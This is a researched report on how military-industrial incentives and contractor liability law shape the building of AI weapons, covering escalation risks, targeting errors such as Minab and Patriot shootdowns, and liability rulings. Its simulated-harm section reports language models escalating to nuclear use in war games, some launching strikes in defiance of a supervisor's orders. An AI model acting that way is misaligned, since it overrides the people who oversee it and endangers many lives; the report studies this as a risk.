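# The military-industrial complex and AI weapons: incentives to build despite catastrophic risk, and proposals to change them

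## What the military-industrial complex is and what counts as an AI weapon

The military-industrial complex is a country's armed forces, the companies that supply them and the legislators who fund both, viewed as a group with a shared interest in military spending. The phrase became famous in the United States in 1961 and is still used mostly in American debate. Over the past decade, weapons and targeting software built on machine learning have entered the arms market. Machine-learning programs derive their rules from example data instead of having a programmer write them. Critics of these AI weapons argue that the people who decide to build them gain from building quickly, while the public bears the risk of a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a major war, nuclear use or a lasting loss of human control over the use of force.

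### Eisenhower's warning

President Dwight Eisenhower, a former commander of the Allied forces in Europe, used the phrase "military-industrial complex" in his televised farewell address on January 17, 1961. He said that the United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War, and that civilian manufacturers had made weapons when needed. The Cold War had "compelled" the country to create a permanent arms industry. He said that three and a half million people worked directly in the defence establishment, and that the country spent more each year on military security than the net income of all its corporations.

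In the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, Eisenhower briefly warns that government must guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex". Such influence can be unsought because residents of a town that depends on an aircraft plant will press their senator to keep the aircraft in production whether or not anyone at the company asks them to.

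Eisenhower warned of a "potential" for misplaced power, which is weaker than saying that power had already been misplaced. He accused no company and did not claim that arms makers start wars. He also called the need for the industry "imperative". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Farewell to the American People*, published by an air force association with its own stake in the matter, complains that critics forget that part. The complaint is fair against anyone who quotes Eisenhower in favour of having no arms industry, but it does not weaken his warning about influence.

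Some readers instead credit Eisenhower with arguments he did not make in the speech. Salisbury (2024), in *Beyond the Iron Triangle*, a doctoral thesis on the history of the concept, says he reasoned that the industry would treat any step towards détente as an unacceptable threat to its business. Eisenhower came closer to that argument at a press conference shortly afterwards, when he spoke of the complex's "insidious penetration of our own minds".

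A draft of Eisenhower's farewell address used the phrase "military-industrial-congressional complex", but he took out "congressional". According to Schlesinger, in *Fifty Years of the Military-Industrial Complex ... Drafting Ike's Farewell*, the president was still planning to deliver the address to Congress and thought it improper to harangue his hosts. Later writers have mostly added Congress back.

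Two less famous passages also bear on AI weapons. Eisenhower warned of a recurring temptation to see some "spectacular and costly action" as the answer to every current difficulty, and his first example was a huge increase in the newer elements of defence. He also worried that research had become so expensive that government contracts were becoming a substitute for intellectual curiosity, and that public policy might become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". In AI, by contrast, private investors now pay for much of the leading research, and the armed forces adapt the results.

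### The iron triangle

Eisenhower named a danger without explaining how it worked, and twenty years later the political analyst Gordon Adams described a mechanism. *The Politics of Defense Contracting* (Adams, 1981) examined eight of the most powerful contractors, including Boeing, Northrop and General Dynamics, and described an "iron triangle" of defence bureaucracy, Congress and industry. Adams argued that these three make weapons policy among themselves, away from the normal competition between interests.

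The triangle holds together because each corner needs something from the other two. Mitnick explains the general logic in *Iron Triangles*, an encyclopedia entry mainly about regulators, and the same logic applies to weapons with small changes.

Legislators want to be re-elected. They want campaign money and jobs for their constituents from companies, and bases and contracts for their districts from the armed forces. They therefore seek seats on the committees that oversee the industries in their districts, so the legislators with the strongest local stake in those industries end up overseeing them.

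Companies want orders from the armed forces. They want Congress to fund those orders and help block legislation that would hurt them. A contractor that spreads subcontracts for an aircraft across forty states gives eighty senators a reason to vote to fund it.

The armed forces want budgets and uneventful hearings from Congress. They look to companies for weapons and for technical knowledge they lack, and some officers and officials want jobs at those companies after they leave government.

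Mitnick describes regulatory agencies that begin by policing an industry and slowly come to serve it, a process political scientists call capture. A defence ministry differs because it is the industry's customer from the start and wants the product, so it will argue for a larger weapons budget without having been captured.

Adams traced the influence through company offices in Washington, campaign contributions from political action committees, the hiring of government personnel, and company seats on federal advisory committees. He emphasized research and development because the agencies and the companies' specialists define a new weapon long before most members of Congress have heard of it. He granted that some closeness between agencies and companies is inevitable and does not always harm the public interest, but he recommended stricter disclosure so that Congress and the public could see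 how the triangle worked. In a passage that Salisbury quotes, Adams wrote that the participants become "unwitting victims of their own isolation" and sincerely believe that they are serving the public.

Writers in this tradition disagree about who leads. The sociologist C. Wright Mills, whose book *The Power Elite* appeared five years before Eisenhower's speech, saw the generals gaining power at the expense of politicians and businessmen. Adams thought the companies dominated. Salisbury doubts that the answer is fixed, and she makes good objections to the triangle. It leaves out universities, which played a large part in weapons research in the 1980s. It treats "industry" or "the government" as one actor, though the parts of each often want different things. Its sides also stay the same regardless of outside events. She instead pictures the complex as a loose, changing collection of parts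 whose joint effects nobody planned, and she cites its waste and gaps in capability as evidence that they were unplanned.

Mitnick has a related doubt, because many officials see themselves as stewards of the public interest, and since the 1970s courts, citizen groups and sometimes the president have intervened in arrangements that used to be closed. He calls the result a "jelly hexagon" of six actors, in which the industry has no guarantee of getting what it wants. The incentives remain, but one cannot infer the outcome from them alone and has to examine particular decisions.

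### Three groups of suppliers

The industrial corner has changed a great deal since Adams wrote. Using case studies and federal data on research contracts, Salisbury finds that a few very large arms companies dominated in the 2000s, after a wave of mergers in the 1990s that the government had encouraged. She then traces a shift from those companies towards the technology giants between 2010 and 2020. Three groups of suppliers now matter for AI weapons.

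Prime contractors hold the main contract for a weapon and hire the other suppliers. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX, General Dynamics and the British company BAE Systems are the largest. The F-35 fighter is a typical product. Lockheed Martin leads the programme, an RTX subsidiary makes the engine, and Northrop Grumman builds the middle of the fuselage.

Defence technology start-ups are venture-funded companies that build military products mainly with private money and then try to sell them. The best known is Anduril, founded in 2017. Its Fury is an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Palantir, which makes data and targeting software, began the same way, but its shares have traded on the stock market since 2020.

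Large technology companies and frontier AI companies form the third group. Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is also a large technology company. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Gov, a version of its Claude model for American national security agencies. Large technology companies had been selling to the government for years before that. Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet won awards worth about $28 billion from 2018 to 2022, according to a count by the nonprofit Tech Inquiry cited by the Watson Institute, a research centre at Brown University. Microsoft had the largest share, at $13.5 billion. Secrecy around large defence and intelligence contracts makes the true sum hard to know. The total is also a poor measure of the companies' weapons work, since they sell the government cloud services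 and ordinary software too.

*When algorithms go to war*, by Privacy International and the Dutch peace organisation PAX, puts the change more strongly: the technology and arms sectors "are fusing into a new military-industrial complex". Both organisations campaign for binding rules, and they deliberately profiled the biggest companies, so the profiles cannot show how far the fusion has gone across the whole industry. They do show that chip makers, cloud providers, start-ups and traditional arms producers now serve the same customer. It is less clear whether these groups share one interest, since a company that earns its money from crewed fighters has reason to fear cheap drones.

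The US Defense Department, on the buying side, has also been called the Department of War since President Donald Trump ordered the use of that second title in September 2025.

### What counts as an AI weapon

In this report, an AI weapon is a weapon or targeting system that uses machine learning to select, recommend or engage targets. This includes software that recommends targets but cannot fire, but not weapons that fire automatically without using machine learning for any of these tasks.

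An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, which is nearly the same definition as in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The Phalanx gun on American warships has met this definition since 1980, because in automatic mode it uses radar to find, track and shoot at incoming missiles. It follows fixed rules and needs no machine learning, so it is autonomous but not an AI weapon. The Turkish company STM, by contrast, advertises machine learning in its Kargu-2, a small explosive drone. In 2021 a UN panel of experts named the Kargu-2 in its account of attacks on retreating forces in Libya, though nobody has shown publicly that the drone chose a target by itself there.

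A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action for a person to approve. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the American armed forces use, combines satellite images, drone video and other data on one screen and marks possible targets for a person to decide on. People dispute how meaningful that decision is when the proposals come fast. Even the two organisations that produced *When algorithms go to war* describe the problem differently. Privacy International lists among its key findings that such systems make meaningful human control impossible, while PAX writes in its summary that they weaken it, which is easier to defend.

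General-purpose models, such as Gemini, Claude and the GPT series, are not trained for any single task. In December 2025 the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a site where its staff can use commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. A model that summarises a maintenance manual there is not an AI weapon, but the same model, unchanged, becomes part of one when an officer has it rank possible targets. Rules on "weapons" are hard to apply to general-purpose models because whether a model is part of a weapon depends on how it is used, which outsiders can rarely see.

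### The claim as a chain

The idea of a military-industrial complex has often been used to explain too much. *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex* (1973) observed that people were using it to account for the cost of defence, the length of the Cold War, and even the cultural values behind riots and assassinations. The oldest accusation is that arms makers push countries into war. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, reports "scant evidence" for this in the American case, but concedes that some of the broader dangers Eisenhower foresaw have come true.

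Recent critics of military AI make a narrower claim. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, argues that defence money for AI increasingly goes to a handful of technology firms and that those firms gain influence over policy. It also argues that the rules on buying and using AI have gaps, and that a rush without safeguards could leave the armed forces with ineffective and unsafe systems. The Watson Institute goes further and predicts that the new suppliers will produce systems that are "ineffective, unpredictable, and unsafe", at the taxpayer's expense. This is a forecast, and nobody outside the armed forces has been able to examine most of these products.

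Put in a form that evidence could contradict, the claim has four links:

1. Private parties gain from building AI weapons. Companies earn revenue, investors earn returns, legislators win jobs for their districts, and officials advance their careers.
2. Other people bear the risk. Economists call such a cost an externality, a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it.
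3. Those who gain have influence over the decision to build.
4. Because of that influence, countries build more AI weapons, or build them sooner or with less care, than they otherwise would.

The gains are the easiest part to document, and few people deny them. The part about risk is more complicated, since an executive would die in a nuclear war like anyone else. The claim depends on the executive's company collecting much of the profit from a weapon while the executive bears a tiny share of the danger it creates. Critics in the Vietnam years already had this imbalance in mind when, as Salisbury recounts, they came to see the complex as a way of "privatising profit while socialising risk".

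Influence is harder to establish than contact, because a company may lobby for a drone that the air force had already decided to buy. The records would show the lobbying even though it changed nothing. Influence can also delay AI weapons, as when an established contractor defends its older aircraft against a cheaper autonomous rival.

The argument depends most on its last link, which is also the hardest to test because it compares the world with one that nobody can observe. The fourth link could be false even if the first three are true. Suppose that fear of China would lead the United States to buy the same autonomous drones on the same schedule even if there were no lobbyists in Washington. The companies would still profit and the public would still carry the risk, but removing the profit would not make anyone safer. Eisenhower's own account allows for this, since he said that the Soviet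 threat had forced the creation of the arms industry. The answer may also differ for "more", "sooner" and "with less care". For example, rivalry between states could determine how many weapons a country buys, while commercial pressure determines how long anyone tests them first.

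## How AI weapons could cause a catastrophe, and how strong the evidence is

Researchers have described four main ways AI weapons could cause a catastrophe, meaning a major war, the use of nuclear weapons or the loss of human control over force. A drone that hits the wrong house kills people but does not by itself cause harm on that scale. Automated weapons on two sides could escalate a fight before anyone can stop it. AI could mislead the people who control nuclear weapons. Cheap autonomous weapons could spread to many states and armed groups. Leaders could also find it easier to start a war when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk.

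### Escalation faster than people can intervene

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe a "flash war". They take the idea from the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off share values within minutes. In a military version, events would have to go roughly like this:

1. Two rivals station automated weapons within reach of each other and let them fire back without asking anyone.
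2. One system fires by mistake, because of a sensor fault, a bug or a manoeuvre that it classifies as an attack.
3. The other side's system returns fire within seconds, and more weapons join in.
4. The exchange destroys something important, such as a crewed ship or a radar station.
5. Both governments take their losses for a deliberate attack and order more strikes.

Commanders can stop this chain early by requiring a person to approve return fire or by capping the number of shots a system may take. Drones also run out of fuel and ammunition. The last step depends on a decision by leaders, who may have hours to think and have often let serious incidents pass.

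The early safeguards slow decisions down. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that each gain in speed makes it harder for people to keep up, which pushes armed forces to hand over more decisions to machines. They cite MonsterMind, a cyber-defence programme of the US National Security Agency that a leak revealed in 2014. It was meant to block attacks automatically and possibly, later, to strike back automatically too.

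The comparison with finance is also limited because an exchange can halt trading for everyone, while two hostile armies have no authority above them that can halt both. In the crash, prices began to recover after an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in a key futures contract for five seconds.

### AI in nuclear command and early warning

AI could contribute to a nuclear war without having authority to launch. Suppose an AI warning system reports an attack that is not happening. Officers who have seen the system get it right many times pass the report up, and a leader with only minutes to decide either launches or puts the country's forces on alert. If the leader orders an alert, the adversary may see missiles being readied and fire first.

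A second, independent sensor can stop this. Submarines that would survive a first strike can too, because they allow a leader to wait, and so can a sceptical officer. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues think a Soviet counterstrike was likely if he had passed the warning on, but no one can know how likely it was, because his superiors would still have had to decide.

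Petrov's case is also mixed evidence about the risks of AI. The system that failed was an older automated one, and a better classifier might have recognised the sunlight on clouds that set it off. But a machine-learning system has no real nuclear attacks to learn from, only tests and simulations, so nobody can be sure how it would behave in a real attack.

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises leave governments free to use AI for the assessments and options that a leader reads before deciding.

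### Cheap weapons in many hands

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, think autonomous weapons will inevitably become available worldwide. They cite a count of at least 24 models of loitering munitions (drones that circle an area, find a target and crash into it) in 16 countries. Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, tracks targets with a Western-built Nvidia computing module.

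The usual account is that rich states pay for the development, then commercial parts and copied software bring the price down, and the weapons reach weaker states and armed groups through sales or theft. Autonomy matters because it removes two limits of remote-controlled drones, which each need an operator and a radio link that an enemy can jam.

The account is less detailed about what happens next. An armed group with a few dozen such drones could carry out assassinations or a massacre, which would be terrible but well short of a catastrophe in the sense used here. To cause a catastrophe, the group would need thousands of drones and enough explosives and launch sites for them, or its attack would have to set off a war between states, perhaps because the victim blamed the wrong government.

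Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard restrictions on AI hardware and software as futile. If they are right, the remaining options are police work, air defence and control of explosives. Controlling explosives looks the most promising, because warheads, unlike software, can't be copied for free.

### Fewer soldiers at risk

In their main argument, Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to lead to more wars even if the weapons follow basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would.

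When machines replace soldiers in combat, a government that attacks expects fewer of its own soldiers to die. Voters and legislators then object less, and the government starts conflicts it would otherwise have avoided or prolongs ones it would have ended. Governments intervene more often against weak enemies, who may respond with terrorism because they cannot inflict casualties on the battlefield. Small clashes between equally strong countries also become more common, and any of them might grow into a major war. Better engineering does not reduce these risks, because better weapons make attacking more tempting.

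But governments are also restrained by other things besides the deaths of their soldiers, because war is expensive, disrupts trade and invites retaliation. Even with machines at the front, people elsewhere can still be killed. On March 1, 2026, an Iranian drone killed six US Army reservists at a command post in Kuwait (CBS News, *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*).

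Losing a machine can even calm a crisis. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the deaths it would cause were disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. But the United States may have been more willing to fly near Iran because no pilot was aboard. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### Observed harm

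Nobody has seen any of these four sequences run from beginning to end, so it is conjecture that any of them would end in catastrophe. Some of the steps have happened, and people have died in them.

The best-documented case involves an automated weapon without machine learning. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23 a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an incoming anti-radar missile and fired, killing both crew members. After that, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, but nobody was hurt. On April 2 Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

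The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radar missiles were too broad, and that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In 2005 a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles while the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties. The task force wanted operators to have more control.

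So a false classification can lead to a lethal shot within a minute even when people are supervising, and the target of an automated system may well shoot back. Both are early steps in a flash war. The later steps did not follow in these cases, but the forces involved were allies with strong reasons to stop.

Targeting in Gaza is the first of these cases to involve machine learning, but the evidence is weaker. In April 2024 +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call described Lavender, an Israeli system that scored residents by how closely they resembled known militants. Six anonymous intelligence officers said it had marked up to 37,000 people. Some said an officer spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, although an internal sample had found the system wrong about one time in ten. At that rate, about 3,700 of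 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked, though not everyone on the list was attacked.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examine every target independently. No outsider has been able to check either account. The officers also said commanders permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. If so, many of the deaths came from that policy and would have happened even with a flawless list.

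More is known about an American strike in Iran. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. American officials thought they were hitting an arms depot, The Washington Post (2026) reported.

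Accounts of AI's part in the Iran school strike have shifted. American planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). In March officials told The New York Times (2026) that the new technology was probably not to blame and that the cause looked like ordinary human error. Officials from the Pentagon's inquiry later told Bloomberg that some military staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there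 is no evidence its software was at fault.

However, CNN's sources said that the military's target-development platform did carry warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Perhaps staff dismissed routine warnings about the age of an entry while trusting Maven to catch anything serious. The Pentagon's full report might settle this, but officials planned to withhold it until after the November 2026 elections.

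None of this reporting establishes that an AI chose the school on its own, and the error in the database was years old. The software more likely contributed by increasing the volume of strikes. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every minute and a half. Even if many had been on lists for years, that pace left little time to recheck them.

Maven has also had trouble recognising objects. According to Military Times, Pentagon data that became public in 2024 put its accuracy at roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and below 30 percent in bad conditions. The data is old, and Maven may have improved since. These figures have little to do with Minab, where the military knew exactly where the building was but had the wrong description of it.

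Minab and Gaza, though not catastrophes in the sense used here, matter because human review is the main safeguard against both a flash war and a false nuclear alarm, and at Minab that review failed under time pressure.

### Simulated harm

No country is known to have taken an AI's advice in a nuclear crisis, so researchers use war games in which language models act as national leaders or advise them. Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2024, on five models that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, though. Most of the models took some violent or nuclear actions, but these were rare. In 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including nuclear strikes launched in defiance of a supervisor's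 orders. Three experiments published in 2026 use more recent models and give very different numbers.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given rung or higher.

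| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes all-out wars that the models did not choose. Payne's game had an accident rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and this rule produced both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. The results in the first column are harder to dismiss, as is the finding that no model ever picked any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. Deadlines also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear rung in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit.

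A much simpler game produced even higher rates. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for a single move on behalf of a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent without risk. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win, did not mention civilians, and ran each version 30 times. Even when the country was already winning and a strike was pointless, GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in every English run. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones.

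Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used multiple-choice questions instead. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them crises, and eight models gave some 380,000 answers. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its crisis answers, but the rate for nuclear threats ranged from 8 to 22 percent across models.

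GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It launched in every English run of Touchent's game, reached the tactical nuclear rung in about two thirds of Payne's runs, and almost never chose to use nuclear weapons in Jensen and colleagues' experiment. The rates evidently depend on the game at least as much as on the model, and none of them is an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis.

The more useful finding is that the models often gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree with one another just as often. But an officer who asks a model once would have no way of knowing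 that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

These experiments are relevant only to AI that advises on nuclear command decisions, since Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make the decision. They provide little evidence about how two sides' automated weapons would interact, which the flash war scenario depends on.

### What AI weapons might prevent

The first serious argument for AI weapons is precision. A weapon that can tell a tank from a bus may need a smaller warhead, and a machine doesn't have to shoot first to save its own life. Hendrycks and colleagues, who want tight limits on such weapons, grant that they may improve both precision and the speed of decisions. But as Minab shows, an accurate missile spares civilians only if the military has identified the target correctly. AI might help with that too. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want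 automated checks of targets against public sources such as Google Maps, and the Minab school had its own website.

If AI weapons prove more precise, they could prevent much of the harm observed so far. Precision would not close any of the four routes to catastrophe, although fewer accidental deaths would give governments fewer reasons to retaliate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues already assume that autonomous weapons will be no worse for civilians than soldiers are, so greater precision does not undermine their argument about the political risk of going to war.

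The second part of the case is that faster defence may deter attacks. Armed forces automated their missile defences because people react too slowly, and a government that expects its attack to fail has less reason to launch one. This is a good answer to the spread of cheap weapons, because automated interceptors may be the only affordable way to stop hundreds of drones at once. It also partly answers the worry about easier wars, at least between equally matched countries, where a strong defence makes attacking harder. But defences can fail for reasons other than speed. According to the Army's own investigation, American and allied forces in Kuwait intercepted most of the Iranian strikes but did not detect the drone that killed the six reservists.

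Better sensors for nuclear warning could give a leader more time, which helps if the leader uses it to check the warning. Faster defence can make a flash war more likely, because automatic return fire is one of the steps that lead to it. That risk depends heavily on what the defence is allowed to hit. A system that fires back at the launch site can extend the fighting into the other side's territory. One that can shoot only at incoming missiles and drones cannot do that, but it can still mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot did in 2003.

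## Why contractors do not pay for the risks they create

A company that builds an AI weapon pays for every month of testing, while most of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. The company therefore has an incentive to test too little, even if its managers are decent and competent. American law often strengthens this incentive by shielding military contractors from liability for some harm that a court could trace to them.

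### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A firm is about to deliver an autonomous weapon that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a disaster costing the world $1 trillion. Another round of tests would cost the firm $30 million and cut the chance to 1 in 2,000.

Tests that cost $30 million and remove a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing $1 trillion are worth $500 million to society. The firm, however, compares their cost with its own share of that $500 million. It runs the tests if it would bear 10 percent of the harm, because they save it $50 million on average, but not if it would bear 1 percent, because they then save it only $5 million. It breaks even at 6 percent, where its share is $30 million.

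Even if the firm were legally liable for all of the harm, it could not pay out more than it has. Suppose it is worth $20 billion. The disaster would bankrupt it, and its owners would lose $20 billion whether the damage came to $21 billion or $1 trillion. If the damage came to $1 trillion, they would bear only 2 percent of it. Halving the risk is then worth only $10 million to them, so they still skip the tests.

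| Most the firm can lose | What the tests are worth to it | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (the whole harm) | $500 million | Yes |
| $60 billion | $30 million | Breaks even |
| $20 billion (all it owns) | $10 million | No |
| $50 million (an insurance deductible, with the government paying the rest) | $25,000 | No |

Real companies have more reason to test than the table suggests, because managers don't want to start a war, engineers object to shoddy work, and a company can lose its next contract after a public failure. But a court would have to trace the disaster to the weapon, and the company would blame the commanders and foreign leaders whose decisions led to it. If the company had a one in four chance of losing in court, the $10 million would shrink to $2.5 million.

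Nobody knows the true odds either. A manager who honestly believed the risk was 1 in 100,000 would calculate that halving it was worth $5 million to the whole world and consider the tests a waste of money.

### The government contractor defence

In the United States, a person injured by a badly designed product can usually sue the manufacturer under state law. Military equipment is partly an exception. In April 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, a division of United Technologies. He argued that the escape hatch was useless underwater because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000.

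An appeals court overturned the award, and the case, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, reached the Supreme Court in 1988. By five votes to four, the justices held that federal law can block such a claim even though Congress had never passed a statute to that effect. They sent the case back to the appeals court to clarify how it had weighed the evidence. Under their ruling, a supplier of military equipment escapes liability for a design defect when it meets three conditions:

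1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to those specifications.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, started from the government's own immunity. People can sue the United States over the negligence of its employees, but not over choices that the law leaves to officials' discretion. Choosing a military design is such a choice because it involves a trade-off between safety and fighting power. If the injured could sue the builder instead, juries would second-guess the same choice and the builder would pass the cost on to the government. Scalia required that the government approve the design and that the equipment conform to it, to make sure that an official, and not only the company, had considered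 the feature in dispute. He also required the company to warn the government of dangers it knew about, because it might otherwise profit from hiding them.

Justice William Brennan objected in his dissent that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who had never noticed the defect. He added that contractors had campaigned for such a defence for years and that Congress had not given them one.

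The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about, which can discourage testing. The $30 million tests in the example might reveal a fault that the firm would have to report, and it might then lose the contract. If the firm never runs the tests, it has nothing to report and can still use the defence.

### Can anyone specify learned behaviour?

An official can see from an engineer's drawing which way a hatch opens, and can check older automation in a similar way. The Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radar missiles were too broad in 2003, but people had written them and an official could have read them. A machine-learning system's rule for telling a missile from a friendly aircraft consists of many numbers set in training, and nobody can tell by reading them what the system will do with an unfamiliar radar track. No court appears to have applied *Boyle* to a system of this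 kind, so one can only infer from the opinion how it would apply.

A contract might specify a result, such as software that identifies tanks correctly 95 percent of the time. Scalia discussed a similar case, in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it. State law could still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature, because nothing in the contract forbids it. The software company could reply that officials who accept 95 percent accuracy have knowingly accepted errors in the other 5 percent. That reply is fair for errors in general, but much weaker if most of the errors involve school buses and nobody in the government knew.

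Officials could instead test a finished model and approve that exact version. This would in one sense be the most precise specification possible, since it fixes every number in the model. But the condition was meant to ensure that officials consider how a model behaves, and an official who approves the numbers has not necessarily done that. Even a diligent official's approval might be no more than what Brennan called a rubber stamp. The company would also need a new approval each time it retrained the model.

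The government contractor defence generally fails for stock products. Scalia wrote that if an officer orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way their hatches open. A general-purpose commercial language model that the Defense Department licenses looks a lot like a stock helicopter, so on this point a frontier AI company may be easier to sue than a prime contractor that builds a targeting system to order.

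AI companies' preference for flexible contracts may also leave them with fewer specifications to rely on. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at such firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, and concluded that they prefer contracts that are revised as the work proceeds over fixed requirements. But these contracts also bring officials into the design repeatedly. Scalia did not care who had devised a design, so long as officials made a real choice in selecting it. A company with minutes of a meeting where officers discussed a particular failure, and accepted it, would have a good defence against liability for that failure.

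If judges follow the reasoning behind the defence, it should therefore not cover behaviour that nobody expected. They may not follow it, and until the question is settled a company benefits, because even an uncertain defence lowers the average cost of being sued.

### Claims from combat

Until April 2026, many contractors had wider protection in war zones. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), a case about the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, the federal appeals court in Washington adopted a rule called combat pre-emption. If a contractor was integrated into combat activities under military command, federal law blocked injury claims arising from that work. Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Government-Contractor Defense* describes the result as "near-categorical immunity".

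The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Fluor provided services at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where in 2016 a Taliban operative working for one of its subcontractors built a suicide bomb that killed five people and wounded 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army had approved the man's employment despite knowing of his Taliban past, but its investigators held Fluor primarily responsible because the company had let him check out tools he did not need and walk around unescorted for nearly an hour.

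Hencely could not sue the government, so he sued Fluor, and the lower courts dismissed the case because the harm arose from combat activities. The Supreme Court reinstated it 6–3 without deciding whether Fluor had been negligent. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a contractor is protected when the government told it to do what it is being sued for, and Fluor had allegedly violated the government's instructions. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, feared that trials would bring commanders into court and expose sensitive documents, since Fluor would defend itself by blaming the Army.

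The ruling probably helps some victims of AI weapons and not others. Suppose targeting software marks a school as a barracks and an officer approves the strike. Thomas left room to protect contractors where the challenged action is really the military's own decision, and a strike that an officer approved looks like one. But if the contract required the supplier to flag entries older than a year and the supplier never built that feature, its position is much closer to Fluor's. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Realigns Government Contractor Defense* advises contractors that clear instructions, and a record of following them, will now be critical. A company can get that protection by asking the military to spell out more of its duties, or by accepting fewer duties.

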